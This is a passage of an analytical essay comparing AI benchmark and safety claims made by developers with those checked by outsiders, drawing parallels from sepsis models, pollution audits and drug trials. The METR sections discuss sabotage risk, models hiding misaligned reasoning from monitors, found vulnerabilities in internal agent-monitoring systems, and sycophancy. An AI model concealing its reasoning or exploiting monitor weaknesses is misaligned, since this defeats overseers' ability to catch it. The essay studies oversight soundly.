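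Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* attributes the delay to Epoch needing OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only in time for OpenAI's presentation of o3 on 20 December. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known that OpenAI was involved, although the agreement allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

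The December disclosure also left out who owned the problems. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it couldn't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI was therefore the only developer that could run the benchmark on its own models in private.

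At the December presentation, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every other model scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI had let it use a lot of computing power on each problem. In April 2025, Epoch tested the o3 that OpenAI had just released and got about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* and Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, give several possible reasons:

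- The model was different. OpenAI's December figures came from a prerelease version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had also tested that version, said that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and everyday products, and that every released version used less computing power.
- The setup may have been different. Epoch thought that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, or more computing power per problem.
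- The problems were different. OpenAI had used a set of 180, and Epoch used a later set of 290.

The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap, so something else must have contributed, such as a difference in the model or the computing power. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If Epoch's larger set of 290 problems contained all 180 earlier ones, and o3 had solved the same 45, it would have scored about 16% (45 / 290) even if it had failed every new problem.

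OpenAI had also published a lower score for o3 in December. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, pointed out that the company had given two figures, one of 10% or less and another of 25% or more. He didn't know what the higher one meant, but suggested that it might reflect a very large amount of computing power, extra tools or a majority vote among many attempts. Epoch's result was close to the lower figure. The gap between OpenAI's higher score and Epoch's result was therefore already present in OpenAI's own figures, and Epoch's test mostly showed which figure was a better guide to the model people could use.

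For o3-mini, a smaller model, OpenAI's announcement again gave one figure of 10% or less and another of 25% or more, as Glazer noted. The model scored 20% when it had eight tries at each problem and 32% when it could use Python, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch got 11%, slightly more than OpenAI's lower figure. If OpenAI had been inflating its ordinary scores, Epoch's result should have been clearly lower than that figure.

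This doesn't clear OpenAI completely, because it chose which number to promote. Chen mentioned the unusual settings, but "over 25%" is much easier to remember than that condition. Even Glazer was shocked by the score at first and expected o3 to do extremely well at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Epoch's test also doesn't settle whether OpenAI gained from seeing the problems. If a company trains a model on the answers, the model will score too high whoever runs the test. The 50 problems with hidden solutions are a better check, because Epoch can compare a model's score on them with its score on the rest. But with only 50 problems, the score of a model that can solve 25% of such problems has a standard error of about 6 points from luck alone, so Epoch could easily miss a leak that added 5 points. OpenAI also sees the statements of these problems, so it could in principle have someone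 solve them.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a bigger problem with the old scores: 42% of the benchmark had contained errors. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12 in June 2026. Having both OpenAI and Epoch run the test did not fix these errors, because a faulty problem can distort a score no matter who runs the test.

The corrected benchmark has 338 problems, and Epoch's page about it mentions OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to some of them. Epoch also publishes its test setup. A model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens on each problem, but must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. A developer that allowed more tokens could honestly report a higher score.

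The best models score so high that there is little left to dispute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest part of the benchmark, which has 43 problems, so the model missed about one.

### Private tests on Arena

On Arena, known in 2025 as Chatbot Arena, visitors rather than developers test the models. They type in their own requests and vote on the answers without knowing which models wrote them. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to those used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

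*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could still influence their published scores, because Arena let them test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. The researchers combined records of about two million contests between models, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected a random sample of contests from January to March 2025 to look for models that developers were testing under false names.

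Meta tested 27 private variants in March alone, just before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 over the full three months. Meta's total is 43 when counting a separate leaderboard for tasks with images. No academic laboratory tested a private variant in that period, and Singh and colleagues think Arena had told only certain companies that they could do so.

The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's variants, so nobody can tell from their data how much the practice raised Llama 4's rating. Instead, they ran an experiment in which they entered the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

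The identical copies scored 17 points apart purely by chance, well within Arena's margins of error of about 21 points either way. A developer who can withdraw the lower score benefits from that luck. If the margins are ordinary 95% ranges, the standard deviation from chance is about 11 points. The calculation used earlier for the best of ten variants would then put the best of 27 identical models a little over 20 points too high on average.

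Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect with variants that differed in quality, but their reported results are inconsistent. They report in the summary that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text that testing 20 raises it by about 50. Either figure would include real differences between the variants as well as luck. The experiment with identical copies is better evidence that the problem exists, but it used only two copies, so it provides little evidence of how large the problem is.

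Some developers also had more chances to train for the test. Models from OpenAI and Google took part in so many contests that each company received an estimated 19 to 20% of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received about 30% between them. Singh and colleagues tested whether such data helps by training versions of a model with different shares of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. A high Arena rating may therefore partly reflect training on the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask.

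Singh and colleagues had a stake in their findings, since many of them worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They began their study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. They disclose this, and also that Cohere entered models privately for the experiment. They acknowledge that private testing can be useful, since it lets Arena's visitors try models still in development. They also think some of the problems may have built up gradually as Arena's organisers made concessions to large companies.

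In December 2024, after Cohere's first enquiries, Arena published a policy that promised to show models at consistent rates. Singh and colleagues say that large differences continued. They asked Arena to ban developers from withdrawing scores and to set a public limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time. The limit would help less than the ban, because the best of three identical models would still score about 9 points too high. If Arena published every result, readers could see how many attempts the developer had needed.

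Results can be biased even when outsiders run the test, as Arena shows. The public asked the questions and scored the answers, and Arena calculated the ratings, but the developer could decide which ratings were published.

### GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Two evaluators' scores may differ partly because of the test setup, which can change a score even when the evaluator stays the same. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games that come without rules or stated goals. The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

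The setups differ mainly in what the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, it retains only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, it also retains its private reasoning, and the software condenses the earlier conversation when it gets too long.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has fuller results for an earlier model, which ARC Prize tested at six levels of reasoning effort:

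| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The higher scores didn't come from a bigger budget, since the adapted setup cost less than the standard one at every effort level. At maximum effort, the adapted run cost about $17,000 and the standard run about $26,000. The adapted setup cost less because it kept the model's earlier work, so the model didn't have to redo it.

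The choice of setup also changes how the companies compare. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is 20.5 points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When the OpenAI and Google models each use an adapted setup, the gap between them shrinks to 2.5 points. Each company therefore has an interest in which setup people consider proper.

OpenAI had pressed for the change. In July 2026 its GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and the company looked into why. On the benchmark's public games, the model scored 13.3% with the official setup. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and old material was condensed instead of deleted. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says both settings are standard in ChatGPT and in Codex,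 its coding agent.

ARC Prize replied that it used the same setup for every company to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both sides had a good point, since someone choosing a product wants to know how it performs with the features it has, while a researcher comparing models may want to give them all the same minimal tools. OpenAI stood to gain from its argument, but when ARC Prize later tried an adapted setup itself, it found an even larger effect in a newer model. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

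Readers can still confuse scores from different setups. The opening of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gives its score of 99.9% but not the 62.7% it scored on the standard setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which makes the improvement look like 92 points. On the standard setup, the improvement was 55 points, which is still huge. The other 37 points came from switching setups.

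A change of setup can therefore produce a gap twice as large as the one between OpenAI's and Epoch's o3 results. Memory probably matters more in a long game than in a mathematics problem, so we can't use the ARC-AGI-3 figures to estimate how much of the o3 gap was due to setup. They do show that a gap of 15 points is no reason to assume dishonesty.

### How to isolate the evaluator

None of these cases shows what happens when only the evaluator changes, but the simulation by Bansal and Maini comes closest. In it, GPT-4o and Claude judged the same pairs of answers. Bansal and Maini converted the judgements into chess-style ratings, which put the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 7 points ahead when GPT-4o judged and 81 points behind when Claude judged.

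| Comparison | Evaluator | Model | Setup | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | Changed | Changed | Probably changed | Over 25% and about 10% |
| Aya-Vision-8B on Arena | Same | Same | Same | 1,052 and 1,069 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Same | Same | Changed | 70.3% and 100% |
| Bansal and Maini's simulation | Changed | Same | Same | 7 points ahead and 81 behind |

The 88-point swing occurred when AI judges made subjective choices between answers. The swing should be much smaller when a program checks the answers.

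A researcher could get a better idea of the usual gap between developers' and outsiders' scores by taking a large collection of published results and averaging the difference wherever both have reported a score for the same model and benchmark. There would be few such cases, since a second party had hardly ever reported a score in the results that Reuel and colleagues collected. Outsiders may also be more likely to repeat a test when the developer's score looks suspicious, which would make the average gap too large. And unless the records include the model version, the number of attempts and the token limit, the gap would reflect differences in setup as well as in honesty.

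A clean comparison of developer and outside scores would fix the test conditions in advance. The developer would give the same version of the model to its own team and to an outside team. Both would use the same software, test items, token limits and number of attempts. They would agree beforehand on how to handle crashed runs and blocked answers, and would publish every run. A neutral body could host the model so that the developer couldn't give the outsiders a slower or more restricted version. Anyone scoring answers by hand would not know which team had produced them.

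If single runs again vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, each team would need to run the test about 16 times to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. At the prices ARC Prize paid to test GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, the two teams' 32 runs would cost between $550,000 and $840,000, so a cheaper benchmark would be more sensible.

Comparing two teams wouldn't be enough to show the effect of independence. If the developer's engineers got a higher score, they might be biased, or they might just be better at running their own model. To separate bias from skill, researchers could recruit many outside teams and tell a random half that they are working for the developer and the rest that they are working for a buyer. Moore and colleagues did this with auditors.

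Holding the setup fixed also removes the main way a team's stake could affect the result. So the study needs a second part, in which the teams get the same model, items and budget but choose the setup, the number of attempts and the headline figure themselves. Suppose both groups average 60% under fixed rules, but when free to choose, teams working for the developer report 67% and teams working for the buyer report 61%. The 6-point difference would then come from choices people make when they have a stake in the result, and a strict common protocol would be enough to remove it. If a gap remained even under fixed rules, the researchers would have to look for something worse, such as teams leaving out runs.

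## Safety findings reported by developers and by outsiders

Outsiders can check a benchmark score by running the benchmark again, but most safety claims aren't scores. When Anthropic says that the risk from a model is "very low", it is summarising a long argument about the model's abilities, its behaviour and the company's precautions. A reviewer can accept the conclusion and still think the argument for it is bad. Since 2025, METR has reviewed all or part of five Anthropic risk reports. Its reviews are probably the fullest public record of what outsiders conclude about a developer's safety claims when they can see some of the private evidence.

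### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It described the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy, and released it with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

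METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the private evidence METR saw. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, the internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not passed a danger threshold. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone at the company had blown the whistle about the report.

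METR then graded 16 of Anthropic's claims. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. The main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably conceal what it was doing on complex tasks, but METR thought the model could in theory pursue a misaligned goal almost automatically, without writing down any of its reasoning. METR considered this unlikely, and the possibility only slightly lowered its confidence in the report's conclusion.

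Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR found them small, clearly marked and reasonable on balance. It asked for a summary of one set of redactions, which covered how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between its models, and Anthropic added some of the detail.

The published review understates how much METR disagreed at first. An earlier draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version lists three significant and nine minor ones. Anthropic had fixed some of the original issues by then, and some in the final version are new. A reader who counts only the issues in the final version will therefore underestimate both the faults in the original report and METR's contribution.

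METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and found the evidence in the first version generally clear. It also had its own estimate of how long a task the model could complete and early results from several unreleased tests, so it didn't have to rely entirely on Anthropic.

METR's own evidence mattered a great deal in the next review. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted it because its own evaluations suggested that the model wasn't capable enough,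 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field.

In that review, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought Anthropic had not adequately supported it. A summary that mentioned only the agreement would be accurate but very misleading. A company that does not adequately support its conclusion about a weak model may do the same with a dangerous one.

Anthropic planned to correct the report, and METR wrote a second review of the expected changes, but recommended that readers use its first review. In the second review, METR (2026) notes that the report relied heavily on private evidence, such as internal tests, but contained no specific redactions for METR to judge. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out. So a developer can withhold evidence from the public by summarising it, without redacting anything.

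In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review of one section of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions. If a developer did veto a review, readers might never learn that it existed.

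### The November 2026 assessment

Anthropic's August report also covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's main systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), but that research was not yet going twice as fast as it would without AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup could plausibly be more than twofold.

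According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are true, but a reader who sees "less than two" might easily imagine 1.3.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, even though it thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

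METR's longer assessment, published the same day, tried to measure the acceleration. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and had no access to them, so it was relying on benchmark scores from Anthropic. (The team member who had been in job talks with Anthropic received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work, according to Bot Mutiny.)

The main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this measure from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they improved after that.

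| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including private evidence | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it |

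The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR said that most of the other ways of analysing the scores fitted the data about equally well. It also said that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later improvement look too big, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

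Most of the team, but not all, settled on "about twice". AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a fair summary but omits how wide the range was and that the finding was restricted to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls the result significant but notes that it's unclear how well it applies to more complex real-world work.

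METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, this would mean that without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Such a speedup may not make models improve 12 times faster, because a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait a week for a training run.

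Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. They covered key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the public version includes the benchmark trend but omits the reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and never saw the unredacted version, so she was in much the same position as other readers.

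Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said that AI was speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid speeding up other developers.

That argument is reasonable and also convenient. Anyone who believes AI is accelerating dangerously has a good reason not to publish instructions for accelerating it further. But this only justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, and other people could examine it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Congress should subpoena the full report.

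The dispute over "less than two" mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. She thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, the company said it had done so. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

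Cotra's reading is plausible, but METR's numbers aren't enough to show whether it is right. METR compared the current pace with a 19-month average that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, while the policy refers to the company's fastest sustained rate, which is harder to double. The true figure could also be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so honest people can disagree about whether it is above 2.

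It is unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred, since fast research might please investors but a crossed threshold invites scrutiny. METR gets more attention for alarming findings than dull ones, but Mowshowitz notes that its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so it probably didn't just find what it was looking for. The best corroboration is that McCandlish, who could see the redacted evidence, broadly agreed.

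### How developers' choices affect the rate of agreement

In the reviews of October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk under review was low. These three agreements do not show that developers' safety claims are generally sound, because developers have a large say in which claims outsiders review. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses private information.

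Suppose a developer makes 100 safety claims, and a competent reviewer with full access would agree with 70 of them. The developer has some idea which claims are weak, so it submits only the 60 it is most confident about, and the reviewer agrees with 54. The published reviews show 90% agreement (54 / 60), but the rate would be 70% for all the claims and only 40% (16 / 40) for those that nobody reviewed. Readers would get far too favorable an impression of the developer's claims even if every review were honest and correct.

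The August 2026 report suggests how this might happen in practice. It covered four kinds of threat, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and METR published reviews of two. One of the others was chemical and biological weapons, and in that part Anthropic disclosed that a safeguard had a gap the company didn't notice for eleven months. METR may simply not have reviewed that part because it specialises in what AI systems can do on their own and has less to offer on biology. But its agreement about two threats is not evidence about the other two.

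The people who wrote the report also chose its four threats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that they left hacking out of the main list. He adds that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not. A request from the trust would have been useful because it would have taken the choice of claims away from the people who wrote them.

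Developers can also narrow a review after it has started. Midway through METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a bad result, but the public still has no verified figure for the split.

Developers can also choose whether to take part in outside reviews. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and none of an equivalent report by another company. The closest is a review of OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights. Companies that invite criticism probably have better arguments than companies that don't, so we may not be able to infer much about the rest of the industry from METR's reviews of Anthropic.

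METR's findings also depend on whether it is reviewing an argument or looking for faults itself. In 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. Another did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

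METR said the 2025 pilot's practices would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review, and it wanted outsiders to do their own assessments as well as check developers' claims. A partial solution would be for the developer to list all its important safety claims and let the reviewer choose which to check, perhaps at random. If the reviewer randomly picked 20 of the 100 claims in the example, it would agree with about 14, giving readers a roughly accurate picture of all 100.

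### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

A rival developer has no reason to choose tests that flatter another company's models. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their in-house tests for misaligned behaviour on each other's public models. Both companies turned off some of their models' external safeguards to allow the tests. They published their results simultaneously that August, both under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

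Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. It judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models, but found worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more likely to go along with misuse. Except for o3, all the models it studied, including its own, showed some sycophancy.

When OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 make up facts, the models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI took this as a sign that they could detect their own uncertainty, but said that so many refusals made them less useful. OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more false statements.

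OpenAI reported both the errors and the correct answers. Either company could have made its own model look better, without saying anything false, by reporting only one of these figures. For example, a model that declines 70 of 100 questions, gets 15 right and gets 15 wrong makes far fewer errors than one that declines 10, gets 40 right and gets 50 wrong, but the second gives far more correct answers.

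A competitor gains if the other company's models look bad, so its criticisms deserve somewhat less weight and its praise deserves more. Anthropic's statement that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models is therefore one of the more believable findings in the exercise. Its criticisms of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 deserve more caution. Anthropic also knew its own models much better than OpenAI's and used tests it had developed itself. OpenAI warned that such differences made a fair, exact comparison difficult.

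The two companies also had reasons to be lenient with each other. A company that published a harsh report could expect one in return, or no invitation next time. Both share an interest in persuading the public that AI companies can check themselves without a regulator. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so the criticisms applied to models that were no longer its newest.

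Still, competitors have skills and computing power that few other outsiders can match, and they aren't hoping for a fee. A smaller company or a university would be a useful addition to an exchange like this, because it would have less reason to fear retaliation.

### Who reports on social impacts

Outsiders can also report on subjects that developers leave out. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers published at model release with 183 later evaluations. They graded each source from 0 (no mention) to 3 (a detailed evaluation) on seven subjects: bias, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They also interviewed people who work for developers.

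The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial. Their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined, although the models were reaching many more people. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and in more depth.

Part of the difference in depth comes from the kinds of document being compared. An academic paper about bias has room to describe its method at length, while a developer has to fit bias into a report that covers many other subjects. The comparison is stronger evidence about which subjects developers cover, because lack of space is a weak explanation for never mentioning a subject.

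Outsiders can't fill every gap in what developers report, because only the developer knows for certain where its training data came from, what it paid the people who labelled it, or how much a training run cost. If the developer doesn't disclose this information, even a more independent evaluator has nothing to evaluate. Reuel and colleagues learned from interviews that companies often give such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators want them.

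### The Epic sepsis model

It is often hard to tell who was right about an AI safety claim because the predicted catastrophe hasn't happened, but medicine has better feedback. Epic, an American health records software company, developed a model to warn hospitals that a patient might be getting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although there was little independent evidence of its accuracy.

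Epic had built the model from about 405,000 patient records from three health systems. The company told customers that the model's area under the curve was between 0.76 and 0.83. This measure is the probability that a patient who gets sepsis will have a higher risk score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the alert level they examined, the model raised an alarm for 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 88 of every 100 alarms were false.

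Some of the gap came from differences in method rather than from Epic's stake in the result. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis by clinical criteria, while Epic had relied on billing codes. They also scored whole hospital stays, checking whether the model had raised a patient's risk score at any point before sepsis began. When they tested whether it could predict sepsis in the next 4 to 24 hours instead, the model scored between 0.72 and 0.76 on the same patients, just reaching the bottom of Epic's range.

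The result also depends on the patients. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the model at nine hospitals in one American network and found that the area under the curve varied from 0.55 to 0.73. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients who had cancer or several illnesses at once.

A later Michigan study found a more basic problem. The model used information such as doctors' orders, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, calculated its accuracy at different stages:

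| Predictions counted | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before a doctor had ordered a blood culture | About 0.5 |

The first figure is better than anything Epic had claimed, and the last is no better than chance. A hospital that wants early warnings should care about the last one, since an alarm isn't much use to a doctor who has already ordered the test. Epic could have reported any of these figures honestly, but an outsider who treats patients was the one to ask which mattered.

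Epic at first defended the model, saying that the 2021 study had ignored the tuning hospitals do before using it. In 2022 Epic overhauled the model, according to the health news outlet STAT. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and depended less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Epic also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients' data before using it.

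## Evidence from pollution audits, drug trials and bond ratings

It's hard to say how much of the gap between Epic's figures and the Michigan researchers' came from Epic's stake in its own model, and nearly every comparison in AI has the same problem. Researchers in three other fields have come closer to an answer because they could compare results for roughly the same factories, drugs or bonds when different parties paid for the test or chose the tester.

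### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney emissions, and sends the results to the state regulator. The factory picks and pays the auditor. The system has formal safeguards. Auditors need a certificate, can lose it for a false report, and can't audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

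Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, and changed the rules for a random half of them over two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
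- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. The researchers could then compare what auditors had reported with what the engineers measured. These are the approximate shares of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the study's regression results:

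| | Auditors' reports | Engineers' measurements | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 |

So under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut this by about 80%.

The old figures for soot and dust from boilers look especially bad. Auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit, but the engineers found that 59% were over it. Auditors reported 73% of factories just under the limit, at 75 to 100% of the legal maximum, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Some auditors probably never took the samples, since a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, far more than factories were paying.

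There is good evidence that the auditors' working arrangements mattered more than any tendency of the new system to attract more honest auditors. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported differently depending on which system a factory was in. The fall in false reports is also much bigger than any effect in the laboratory studies of auditors' bias, although faking a reading is a more blatant offence than favouring a client in a hard case.

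A survey about six months after the last audits found that factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The estimated reduction is somewhat fragile. It falls to 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were real.

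The experiment doesn't show what independence does by itself, because the researchers changed several things together (who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid and whether anyone checked) and the sample was too small to test them separately. Weaker evidence from timing suggests that the bonus for accuracy had an effect of its own. When it began in the second year, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system.

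Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depended on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business even with some checking, and without checks a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. Copying only the central pool for AI, as some people have proposed, might not cut false reports by 80%.

### Who funds drug trials

Medicine has far more studies of funding, but most are comparisons of existing trials rather than experiments. The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research. It gathered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers draw on more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and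 the Body of Medical Science*.

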